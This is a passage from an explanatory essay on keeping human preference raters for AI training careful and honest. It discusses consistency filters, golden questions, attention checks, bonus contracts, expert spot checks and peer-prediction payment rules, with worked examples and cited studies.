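Filtering out raters can shift the results in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered the raters in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 18.6% of the harm verdicts flipped. They also reported that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that amount and make the remaining raters look stricter as a group.

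The removed raters may not have been worse. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on one theme can therefore score as less consistent than someone who rates them all the same. Some verdicts would also probably change with any split of the raters. In simulated panels of five, verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

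The researchers found no clear gap between good and bad raters, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. The researchers did not determine whether filtering or weighting raters this way produces a better reward model.

### What a false accusation costs

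Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many honest raters when cheats are rare. Suppose a platform shows each of 1,000 raters 20 pairs twice, and flags anyone who makes the same choice both times on fewer than 15 pairs. If 50 raters click at random and the other 950 are honest and repeat their choices 90% of the time, the test flags about 49 of the random clickers and about 11 of the honest raters.

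If the pairs are harder and honest raters repeat only 80% of their choices, the same test still flags 49 random clickers, but it also flags about 186 honest raters, who would make up nearly four in five of everyone flagged.

For someone who works 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, a four-week suspension costs $1,200. The rater may lose more if the platform withholds pay for finished work or the vendor excludes them from other clients' projects. They also have little chance to appeal if nobody explains the accusation, as happens to contractors suspected of using AI on OpenAI projects. A platform that suspects inconsistency could show the rater the two conflicting choices and ask about them, since there may be an innocent explanation.

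A developer can give a rater's labels less weight on weaker evidence than it should need to take away the rater's income. It could reduce the weight of all the flagged raters' labels immediately, keep paying the raters, and test them again on new pairs. In the harder example, requiring two failures would cut the number of honest raters accused from 186 to about 36 and still catch 48 of the 50 random clickers. But if the second test measures agreement with the majority, it doesn't protect people with unusual tastes, because they will probably fail again for the same reason.

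## Do hidden test questions and bonuses keep raters careful?

A developer can test raters without comparing them with one another if it already knows some of the right answers. Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80, and one answer gives 12 while the other gives 18. A rater who chooses 18 probably didn't check. Pairs like this, hidden among a rater's ordinary tasks, are called golden questions. The developer can block raters who get too many wrong or pay a bonus to those who get enough right. Raters then have a reason to read every pair, as long as they can't tell which ones are golden questions.

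*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of image generators, first required workers to score at least 85% on an exam. After that, each task had a 10% chance of being a golden question, drawn from a pool of about 2,000, and wrong answers got workers blocked. Most researchers do much less. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that only 6% of papers using people to evaluate long AI-generated texts mention filters such as attention checks, and 22% mention any procedure to ensure quality. Commercial vendors may be stricter.

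### What attention checks miss

An attention check is a simpler test, such as the instruction "Please select the first option" in the middle of a task. Passing it shows that a rater read the instruction, but not that they compared the two answers.

Attention checks also misclassify people. As *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) points out, careless people sometimes pass by luck, careful people sometimes misread the instruction, and adding more checks doesn't by itself remove this error. Survey designers built these checks to catch inattentive people and simple bots, but AI agents now pass them about as easily as typical participants do, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

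Pass rates depend heavily on what a check requires. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that only four of 424 people recruited from a pre-qualified Prolific pool failed simple checks unrelated to the task. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel highlights. They included two examples with known answers, one of which listed views of the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed.

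Schmidtová and her coauthors call these examples attention checks, but the examples work like golden questions because passing them requires doing the actual task. The low pass rate did reflect poor work. Experts reviewed 60 of the errors that workers had marked and found that 32 weren't errors. The two projects used different workers and tasks, so the type of check isn't the only reason one had a 1% failure rate and the other 76%.

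### How many golden questions a test needs

A rater who guesses between two answers gets half the golden questions right on average. The table shows how often three kinds of rater would reach a pass mark of 80%.

| Rater | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time (50% right) | 5.5% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| Reads half the pairs and guesses the rest (75% right) | 53% | 41% | 15% |
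| Reads every pair (95% right) | 98.9% | 99.7% | Almost always |

Twenty test questions are enough to catch nearly all raters who guess every time, but two in five of those who read only half the pairs would still pass. Catching most of that group takes about a hundred questions.

Few raters stay long enough to answer 20 hidden test questions. If a tenth of the tasks are test questions, a rater has to complete about 200 tasks to reach 20, which takes about 17 hours at 12 comparisons an hour. The raters for NVIDIA's 2025 dataset supplied only about 20 to 30 labels each, so giving everyone 20 test questions would have increased the work by about 67% to 100%.

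In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions, whose answers are already known, should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides. For 25 labels, that means five. A rater who guesses between two options has a 3% chance of getting all five right and a 19% chance of getting at least four. The rule comes from research on numerical estimates, such as guessing a product's price, so it may not suit preference labels.

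### A contract with a bonus

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse what happens when pay depends on these tests. They use a principal-agent model, which economists developed for situations where one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. Here the developer is the principal and the rater is the agent:

1. The developer announces a base wage, a bonus and a pass mark.
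2. The rater sees these terms and chooses a level of effort, θ, between 0 and 1.
3. The developer can't see θ, so it estimates it from the rater's answers to n golden questions. Its estimate is the value of θ that makes those answers most likely.
4. The developer pays the base wage, and adds the bonus if the estimate passes.

The rater weighs the expected pay against the effort and turns down the job if there is a better option. The developer must balance the benefit of better labels against higher wages. Liu and colleagues compare the result with an ideal contract, in which the developer can observe and control the rater's effort and pays just enough to make the job worth taking.

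They describe two ways in which a rater might put in less effort. One is skipping, as in the model behind the self-consistency check: the rater judges a share θ of pairs carefully and guesses the rest. The other is skimming, where the rater looks at every pair but notices differences less reliably. Skimming is a noisier version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r(A) − r(B)))

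At θ = 1 this is the ordinary model, and at θ = 0 it is a coin flip.

If a golden question has a score gap of 6, a fully careful rater chooses the better answer 99.8% of the time. With θ at 0.5, a rater who skips is right 75% of the time, and one who skims is right 95% of the time. On an ordinary pair with a gap of 1, the same skimming lowers the chance of choosing the better answer from 73% to 62%. Easy golden questions can therefore catch raters who skip pairs but miss those who skim them.

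### Why extra questions help so slowly

If a rater's accuracy is fixed well above the pass mark, testing theory predicts that the chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially as the number of test questions grows. But a rater who knows about the bonus can adjust their effort to the test.

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a rater gets 88% of the pairs right. With 100 golden questions, luck typically moves the score by about three percentage points, so 88% leaves a reasonable safety margin. With 10,000 questions, luck moves it by only about a third of a point, so the rater could let their accuracy slip to 82% and still almost always pass. The developer can raise the pass mark to get more effort, but the rater will again settle just above it.

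A more precise test therefore leads the rater to keep a smaller margin, and the chance of failing falls much more slowly than it would at a fixed level of effort. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept even a small chance of losing the bonus. This makes the contract worse for the developer than the ideal one, by an amount that shrinks only slowly:

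shortfall ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

Going from 100 to 400 golden questions would cut the shortfall by about 56%. If the shortfall shrank exponentially instead, and the first 100 questions cut it to a tenth of its original size, 400 would cut it to a ten-thousandth. These rates apply to tests with many questions and don't indicate how big the shortfall is to begin with.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show that paying raters for each correct answer works better than offering an all-or-nothing bonus. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so 400 questions leave a quarter of the shortfall that 100 do. They prove that no contract can improve on that rate under their assumptions. However, a rater who guesses would still earn half of these payments, so the developer would need to set a lower base wage. The later paper also notes that this payment rule gives the developer less clear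 control over raters' effort.

Both results depend on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. If they could choose only between a few fixed levels, such as reading everything or nothing, they couldn't settle just above the pass mark, and the exponential rate would return.

### What golden questions revealed on Prolific

Liu, Cai and their coauthors also compared golden questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 Prolific workers. Each worker saw nine pairs of chatbot answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were tests. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both tests right earned a bonus of half that amount. The researchers told workers in the instructions that the bonus depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions.

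The researchers chose the tests by running the Skywork reward model over part of the dataset and taking the two pairs with its most confident predictions. A second reward model, trained on this dataset, gave the preferred response in each pair a probability above 99.99%. Half the workers saw these two pairs unchanged, as golden questions. The other half saw them as attention checks, with an added sentence telling workers which response to select.

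The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, using the dataset's original labels as the right answers. They had picked pairs on which a reward model was at least 90% confident in the original label.

| Test | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

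The golden questions separated better workers from worse ones by about four points more than the attention checks did. But with 45 workers per group and seven pairs each, chance would typically move that difference by five points or more. The result is therefore weak evidence that golden questions work better, though it is in the direction the researchers expected.

The attention checks also had a flaw that could have made them look worse. One prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. The main instruction was to choose the safer response, but the added sentence told workers to select the response that explained how. A careful worker who followed the main instruction would have failed the check.

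### Whether bonuses improve the work

The Prolific experiment offered everyone the bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article and asked 1,000 workers to find them for a base pay of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who weren't offered a bonus.

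Giving everyone the extra $1 unconditionally worked equally well, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers already behave as if their pay depends on quality, because a buyer can reject bad work. When the researchers guaranteed the base pay to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

Buyers may rarely reject bad work. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that Prolific workers who used ChatGPT were almost always paid, even when a study's instructions prohibited AI. If raters learn that rejection is unlikely, the threat of it will presumably motivate them less.

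In the proofreading task, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, but each additional dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more mistakes. The pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found gave similar results, while requiring 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Bonuses also improved performance when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but had little or no effect when they transcribed handwriting or speech. Workers who spent longer did better in the tasks where bonuses helped, while time made no clear difference in the transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. Preference labelling probably includes both kinds of task. Extra time helps a rater find a false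 claim in a long answer, but it may not help a rater who has no opinion about which of two poems is better.

Even a large bonus doesn't guarantee good work. After three pilot studies, Schmidtová and her coauthors offered workers a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of a base rate of £8, but only 24% passed. They didn't test a group without a bonus, so the bonus may still have raised the pass rate.

Feedback may help where bonuses don't. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, with up to 14 faces per image. They tried five changes, including bonuses after the task and higher pay for images with more faces. Only showing workers their results on golden questions during the task improved quality. Workers were about 7% more accurate in the best version, which also included warnings and bonuses, than in the original task. But feedback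 reveals which questions were golden, so the developer has to replace them more often.

### Choosing questions that are certain but look ordinary

Liu, Cai and their coauthors use their model to derive two criteria for golden questions. The answer should be highly certain, because otherwise the developer can't tell a careless rater from one with different tastes. The question should also look like an ordinary task, or raters will be careful only when they recognise a test.

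These criteria conflict because many ordinary pairs are close calls. The researchers give two similar histories of the bed and two lists of tips for attending a seminar as examples of unsuitable pairs. A pair in which one answer explains how to smuggle weapons is much more clear-cut, but it would stand out among lists of tips.

A developer can compromise by using less obvious golden questions, but it then needs more of them. Suppose careful raters get these questions right 80% of the time, instead of 95% for the obvious ones. By a formula in *How Humans Help LLMs*, each less obvious question gives about 28% as much information as an obvious one about a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs, so the developer would need between three and four times as many.

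Reward models make it easy to find candidate test questions. On most of the six datasets that Liu, Cai and their coauthors tested, a reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Some answer keys could still be wrong, so the researchers suggest that human experts check the selected pairs.

Checking the answers doesn't remove the reward model's biases, though. If the model favours long answers, it will be most certain about pairs where the better answer is also the longer one. Even if every answer key is right, the longer answer might be correct in 80% of the golden questions. A rater who always clicks the longer answer without reading would score 80% and might earn the bonus. The developer can prevent this by choosing golden questions in which the longer answer is right half the time.

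A developer can also choose test questions on which people have already agreed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four that had produced very high agreement in an earlier round. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, added questions on which all three workers had given the same answer. It also revised or removed a few of the original golden questions that workers consistently got wrong. Workers could also challenge an answer key, and some did so successfully.

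Like the other checks, golden questions can miss raters who copy a chatbot or lie about only one company. When Schmidtová and her coauthors gave language models the check that most workers failed, two of the models passed.

### How raters learn the test set

Raters can also pass by finding out which questions are golden. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in that lets workers pool information about the tasks they see. The plug-in relies on each buyer having only a limited number of golden questions.

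Raters can identify golden questions by comparing their queues. Suppose 300 raters label 10,000 ordinary pairs, with three raters per pair, and each rater also gets ten golden questions from a pool of 50. If 20 raters compare their queues, about 40 of the 50 golden questions will appear in at least three of them, along with only two or three ordinary pairs. Anyone with a list of these repeated items could then recognise most of the tests. One person with 20 accounts could do this alone. Separate raters could do it through WhatsApp groups, where *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that many labellers already trade advice and tricks.

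Checco and colleagues found that workers using the plug-in spent more time on suspected golden questions but didn't neglect the others, so their work improved overall. This may not hold for workers who join such a scheme to avoid work, or who have a chatbot answer all the other questions.

One defense is to rotate the golden questions. CrowdFlower, the platform used for *SemStyle*, never showed a worker the same one twice. This limits how much each person can do, since a pool of 50 golden questions runs out after 500 tasks if a tenth of the tasks are golden. The rule applies to accounts rather than people, so someone with several accounts can still see the same question repeatedly. A developer can automatically make new golden questions by altering old ones, but Checco and colleagues report that their attack still works against various versions of this method.

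Golden questions also cost money, even when raters haven't learned to recognize them. If these questions make up a tenth of paid tasks, each useful label costs about 11% more, before counting the cost of writing and checking them.

### Spot checks by experts

A developer can have an expert review a random sample of a rater's finished work instead of planting test questions. Raters can't learn the test set in advance, because any pair might be checked.

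*VQA Therapy* (2023), an image-labelling project, reviewed ten random tasks from each of its 20 workers and gave feedback where needed. Twelve workers passed the first review, 18 passed the second and all 20 passed the third. The project then kept sampling work, looked more closely at anyone whose answers showed unusual patterns, and noticed hardly any problems after the first week. Reviewing ten tasks per worker was enough to find misunderstandings that feedback could fix, but reviewers could recognise a mistake in this kind of labelling.

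Checks on preference labels are much more expensive. Liu and colleagues estimated that datasets with many close calls need 100 to 500 checks per rater. If an expert earns $50 an hour and judges 12 pairs in that time, those checks would cost about $420 to $2,080 per rater. At the same speed, a rater paid $15 an hour would earn $1,250 for labeling 1,000 pairs. The estimate was far lower for the one dataset where most preferences were clear, so a developer can save money by having experts look only for obvious errors. To pay raters for honesty on matters of taste, a developer needs a method that doesn't depend on known answers.

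Experts can also focus on the raters who seem most likely to cause problems. In *AI-Assisted Submissions*, 68% of the workers observed had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of workers accounted for nearly two thirds of those submissions. The true rate of chatbot use may be higher, because the researchers didn't see workers' use of other chatbots. If cheating on preference labels is similarly concentrated, a few random checks on everyone, followed by more on suspicious accounts, would cost much less than checking everyone heavily.

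*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, used a similar approach. Software flagged raters for patterns such as inconsistent answers or very fast work, and people then reviewed the flagged cases. Reviewers looked at how long a rater had spent on individual images, and they could keep a rater's work if the written comments were thoughtful.

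## Can raters be paid to be honest when no right answer is known?

Golden questions and expert checks need someone to supply a right answer. Peer prediction avoids this by paying each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports. Its designers look for payment rules under which honest labels earn the most, even on matters of taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists such payments among the ways to collect feedback for RLHF, though researchers developed many of them for product reviews and student grading.

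### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious rule is to pay a rater $1 if her label matches that of another rater who saw the same pair. Suppose raters in some pool choose the more detailed answer on 70% of pairs, but on one pair Nora prefers the short answer. Her own reaction is a sign that this detailed answer is worse than most, so she raises her estimate of the chance that another rater would choose the short one from 30% to 40%. She still expects a 60% chance that the other rater would choose the detailed one, so she would earn an average of 40 cents for an honest label and 60 cents for a false one.

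Raters can also match every time, and earn the full dollar without reading anything, if they all click the left-hand answer. Honest raters in Nora's pool would match on only 64% of pairs. Shuffling the positions separately for each rater prevents this, but raters could still match by all choosing the longer answer.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) states that paying for agreement rewards honesty when raters, whatever their opinion, expect other raters to be more likely to share it than to hold any other, a condition Nora doesn't meet.

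### Three repairs

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "peer prediction" in 2005. Their method treats a label as a forecast of another rater's label. In Nora's pool, someone who prefers the short answer should give a 40% chance that the next rater does too, and someone who prefers the detailed answer should give about 26%. If Nora reports "short", the platform enters a forecast of 40% on her behalf, and if she reports "detailed", it enters 26%. It then pays her by a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast most, on average, when it matches the forecaster's real belief. One such rule is:

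payment = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the other rater chooses the short answer and 0 if not. Nora believes the chance of a 1 is 40%, so she earns 76 cents on average if she reports that honestly and 74 cents if she lies. If a two-cent difference is too small to matter, the platform can multiply the payments.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out two weaknesses. The platform has to know in advance how raters' opinions are related, and raters as a group may earn more by being dishonest. In Nora's pool, raters who all report "detailed" on every pair would earn 93 cents each, compared with an average of 79 cents if all were honest. No rater could earn more by being the only one to report differently, so this is an equilibrium, just as honesty is.

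Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need for advance knowledge by asking raters for it. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer then earns a score that depends on whether it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If 30% of raters choose the short answer and the average prediction is 25%, everyone who chose it scores ln(30/25), or about 0.18. Those who chose the detailed answer score ln(70/75), or about −0.07. Raters also earn a second score for accurate predictions. Nora expects 40% of people to share her view, but she knows that most of the others prefer the detailed answer and will predict only 26%. She therefore expects the short answer to be more common than predicted, which gives her a reason to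 report it.

The guarantee holds only as the number of raters per question grows very large. NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair for its 2025 dataset, which is far too few. A later version works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that it pays raters the maximum when they all give the same answer. Under both versions, raters must also make a prediction with every label.

Dasgupta and Ghosh went back to paying for agreement, but subtracted the agreement that would happen anyway. In the simplest version, a rater gains a point for matching another rater on the same task and loses a point if their label matches the one that person gave on an unrelated task. Nora's honest label matches with probability 0.4 on the same pair and 0.3 on an unrelated one, so she earns 0.1 points on average. If everyone always clicks "detailed", they match on every task, so the points they gain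 and lose cancel and they earn nothing.

| Payment rule | Nora is honest | Nora lies | Everyone is honest | Everyone reports "detailed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Miller and colleagues' forecast | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Agreement minus expected agreement | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their full rule, raters earn the most in the equilibrium where they work carefully and report honestly. This becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who will always be honest. The platform doesn't need to know who that rater is.

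The expected reward for honesty is small relative to the luck involved, though. If the effort of reading a pair is worth $0.50 to a rater, and honesty earns 0.06 points more than clicking "detailed" every time, a point has to be worth at least $8.33 to make reading worthwhile. A rater could then gain or lose that much on a single label. Over 100 independent pairs, honest raters in this pool would expect 6 points each, but about one in six would finish below zero.

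The rule also works better for judging hidden facts than for reporting fixed tastes. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every task has a right answer that the platform can't see. A rater who sincerely prefers the more detailed answer in every pair would earn zero, the same as one who clicks "detailed" without reading.

### A payment designed for comparisons

Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks works if the tasks are independent and alike. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt are not independent, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses that connection to set payments.

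Their rule needs three answers to the same prompt, a, a′ and a″, and three raters:

- Rater i compares a with a′.
- Rater j compares a″ with a′.
- Rater k compares a″ with a.

The platform records each label s as +1 if the rater prefers the first answer and −1 if they prefer the second. It pays rater i:

sᵢsⱼ − sᵢsₖ

The product of two labels is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Rater i therefore earns 2 for matching j but not k, loses 2 for matching k but not j, and earns 0 otherwise.

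If i prefers a to a′, then a is probably a good answer and a′ a weaker one. The third answer, a″, is therefore more likely to beat a′ than to beat a, so j is more likely than k to report +1. If i prefers a′, then by the same reasoning j is more likely than k to report −1. Either way, an honest i should expect to agree with j more often than with k.

Suppose j's label matches i's true view with probability 0.6 and k's matches it with probability 0.4. If i is honest, sᵢsⱼ averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and sᵢsₖ averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the payment averages 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. If i lies, both products change sign and the payment averages −0.4. If i always reports +1, the label is true on half the pairs and false on the other half, so the payment averages 0.

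Even perfect raters would earn only 0.67 on average. If everyone agrees on the ranking of the three answers, rater i earns 2 when a″ ranks between a and a′, and nothing otherwise. When a″ is chosen at random, it ranks between them a third of the time.

The argument depends on an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of the other two. For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, more than 70% must prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this assumption because it adds the score gaps together. In this example, it predicts 78%.

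The weaker assumption that a majority prefers A to C isn't enough to make honesty pay. Chen, Feng and Yu give an example in which 90% of people prefer the best answer to the middle one and 90% prefer the middle one to the worst, but only 60% prefer the best to the worst. An honest rater would match j on about 45% of pairs and k on 55%. The rater would lose 0.21 per label by being honest and gain 0.21 by lying.

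They also assume that raters have similar tastes and that neither answer is the favourite before raters read them. They acknowledge that the first assumption can fail when opinions are polarised. If 60% of raters rank answers one way and 40% rank them in the reverse order, an honest rater in the minority loses 0.13 per label on average, and could earn 0.13 by adopting the majority's view. Nora's position is different because her opinion about one pair, though less common, is still evidence that others may share it.

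Under these assumptions, honesty is each rater's best choice if the others are honest. Raters also earn more when everyone is honest than in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy, except one where everyone reverses every label, which pays the same. A developer could detect that reversal with a few pairs whose answers it knows. Chen, Feng and Yu don't rule out better-paid equilibria where raters use different strategies, but think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

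The rule can be used even if only one person labels each pair, but it requires at least three answers per prompt. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which would have been enough.

### Tests on sushi and music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on a Japanese survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each of 249 people would have earned, averaging over 100 random sets of three kinds of sushi and two other raters. Over 75% would have had positive earnings with the real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A person who answered at random while the others kept their real rankings would have tended to earn less.

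The researchers chose this group to fit their assumptions. The 249 were all women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan. Even so, up to a quarter of them would have earned nothing or lost money. Further tests on other groups suggested that the method tolerates some differences in taste.

The music test used a version of the rule adapted to social networks, where friends tend to have similar tastes. A person gains by matching a friend's report and loses by matching a stranger's. The question was whether each of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga, and 32.3% did. Truthful reports would have earned an average of 0.37, with more than 76% of users earning a positive amount. Random reports would have earned about zero.

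Honest reports would have paid better than random ones in both tests. But nobody received these payments or knew about them, so the results don't show whether the payments would have made people more honest.

### When the pay depends on a pass mark

These guarantees concern average earnings, but platforms often pay a bonus only to raters who pass a threshold. Zhang and colleagues show that lying can then be the better choice. One of their examples is the peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on a rarer label. In Nora's pool, matching on "short" would pay 3.33 (1/0.3) and matching on "detailed" would pay 1.43 (1/0.7). Honesty earns the most on average, but an honest rater gets the top payment on only 12% of pairs, while a rater who always reports "short" gets it on 30%. A rater who needs the top payment to win a bonus therefore has a better chance by always reporting "short".

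The researchers want a stronger guarantee, that whatever level of pay a rater hopes to reach, honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. A platform can always achieve this by holding a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. Pay then depends much more on luck and less on effort.

Their alternative, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many labels of each kind count towards a rater's score. Suppose the quota is 50 "short" and 50 "detailed" labels. If a rater reports "detailed" 70 times, the platform randomly flips 20 of those labels when it calculates agreement. A rater who reports "detailed" 100 times has 50 flipped and scores like someone who guessed, so over-reporting the popular answer brings no benefit. This method gives the stronger guarantee when there are two possible labels and raters' opinions are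 positively correlated. In most settings the researchers tested with two labels, scores based on even a simple 50–50 quota responded to effort better than scores from the other methods with the same guarantee.

### Paying for agreement on whole rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues showed in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) that paying raters for agreement can work if they rank several answers. The platform compares two raters' rankings, adding a point for each pair of answers they order the same way and subtracting one for each pair they order differently. Four answers make six pairs, so two raters who agree on five and disagree on one earn 4 points each.

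This avoids Nora's problem only if raters can't predict which answer will be popular. If every answer is equally likely to be the best before anyone reads it, a rater who prefers A to B should think another rater is more likely than not to agree. The researchers prove that honest rating then has the stronger guarantee that Zhang and colleagues wanted, even if some raters are more accurate than others. The assumption fails in Nora's pool because everybody knows that detailed answers usually win.

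When raters rank different sets of answers, the platform must score each rater against one randomly chosen peer. Adding up the scores from all peers can undermine the guarantee of honesty, because lying may sometimes reduce a rater's risk of getting the lowest payment.

Raters could still collect full pay by all copying the order in which the answers appear. The researchers suggest shuffling the answers, and even rephrasing them, separately for each rater. They acknowledge that raters could still coordinate on something the shuffling doesn't change.

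The researchers tested the method on simulated raters and on the sushi survey. In the simulations, honest rankings had a better chance of reaching every level of pay, as the theory predicts. With the sushi data, this was true at most levels but not all. When the researchers swapped neighbouring items in one person's ranking, that person's average pay fell as the number of swaps grew.

### What several accounts can do

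All these payments work only if the other labels come from other people. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume in a footnote that raters don't know who else is judging their tasks, so they can't collude. A person who controls raters i, j and k in the three-answer scheme can set sᵢ = +1, sⱼ = +1 and sₖ = −1 without reading anything. Rater i then earns 1 − (−1) = 2 every time, five times the honest average in the earlier example.

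The person gains less if the platform pays all three accounts from the same three labels, because j and k then earn 0. The person still earns 0.67 per label, two thirds more than honest work would earn. Someone who controls only i and j, with an honest stranger as k, can give i an average of 1.

Random assignment makes this much harder. Suppose the platform draws j and k at random from a large pool after all the labels are in, and one person controls 10% of the accounts and always chooses the longer answer. If honest raters' choices are unrelated to length, that person's accounts average about 0.07 per label, while honest raters average 0.36. The person would need 37.5% of the accounts to earn as much per label as the honest raters do.

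However, a gain of 0.07 may be enough for someone who uses a program to do the clicking, since that takes almost no effort. The platform can reduce the gain by never scoring accounts that share a device or payout method against each other. Random assignment also helps less in a small pool. A project that needs a dozen doctors who speak a particular language may not be able to find ones who don't know each other.

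### Shared cues and occasional checks

Raters can coordinate without knowing one another. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider raters who can observe something about an item without properly evaluating it. Students grading essays, for example, can quickly judge length or count spelling mistakes. If they all grade by spelling, their grades will agree closely and take little effort.

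The researchers prove that no payment rule based only on raters' reports can guarantee that honest work pays best in every such case. The proof covers rules that work for any group of three or more raters without advance knowledge of how their opinions are related. The platform sees only that the reports are correlated, so it can't tell whether they reflect quality or spelling.

The three-answer payment has the same weakness. If everyone chooses the longer answer, their labels form perfectly consistent rankings and earn an average of 0.67 each. Honest raters, who sometimes disagree, earn 0.4 in the earlier example. A chatbot gives raters an even better shared cue, because its choices are consistent and usually look sensible. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data* proposes crediting labels only for what they add beyond a chatbot's predictions.

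Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the simpler method of checking a few reports against a trusted person's judgement and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that this requires no more checking than combining checks with peer prediction, for all the peer-prediction rules of this kind that they knew of.

Paying raters for agreement can increase the share of labels a platform has to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading carefully takes effort a rater values at $0.20 per label, and that a careful label earns $4 more on average than a careless one when the platform checks it. Checking 5% of labels is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, because 5% of $4 is $0.20. Now suppose the platform also pays for agreement on the unchecked labels, and everyone else chooses the longer answer. A rater who starts reading carefully will match the others less often and might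 lose $0.10 on each unchecked label. The platform then has to check about 7.3% of labels to make careful reading worthwhile.

The comparison concerns a pool of raters who have settled on a cue that takes little effort to check. But if the other raters are already honest, paying for agreement gives a rater another reason to be honest. The researchers also assume that the size of the rewards doesn't matter to the platform, which is reasonable for course grades but not for wages.

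Dasgupta and Ghosh had taken the opposite view, calling checking very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate people. For preference labels, the cost depends on how reliable the trusted judgement is. In the earlier example with close calls, an expert agreed with a careful rater 73% of the time and with a random clicker 50%. To make careful work earn $4 more per check, the platform would need to pay about $17 for each match. It would also be paying raters to imitate the expert's taste, which peer prediction was supposed to avoid.

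### Whether the payments track quality

A payment rule can reward honesty on average and still treat individual raters unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested how closely payments follow the quality of each person's work. They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' work per assignment, and used about 10,900 real grades from four runs of a university algorithms course.

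Most peer-prediction rules did worse than a simple baseline that scored students by how close their grades came to the group's average. In the simulations, the baseline ranked graders well by accuracy if everyone was honest. But a student could easily improve their rank by moving every grade towards the expected average, whatever they thought of the work.

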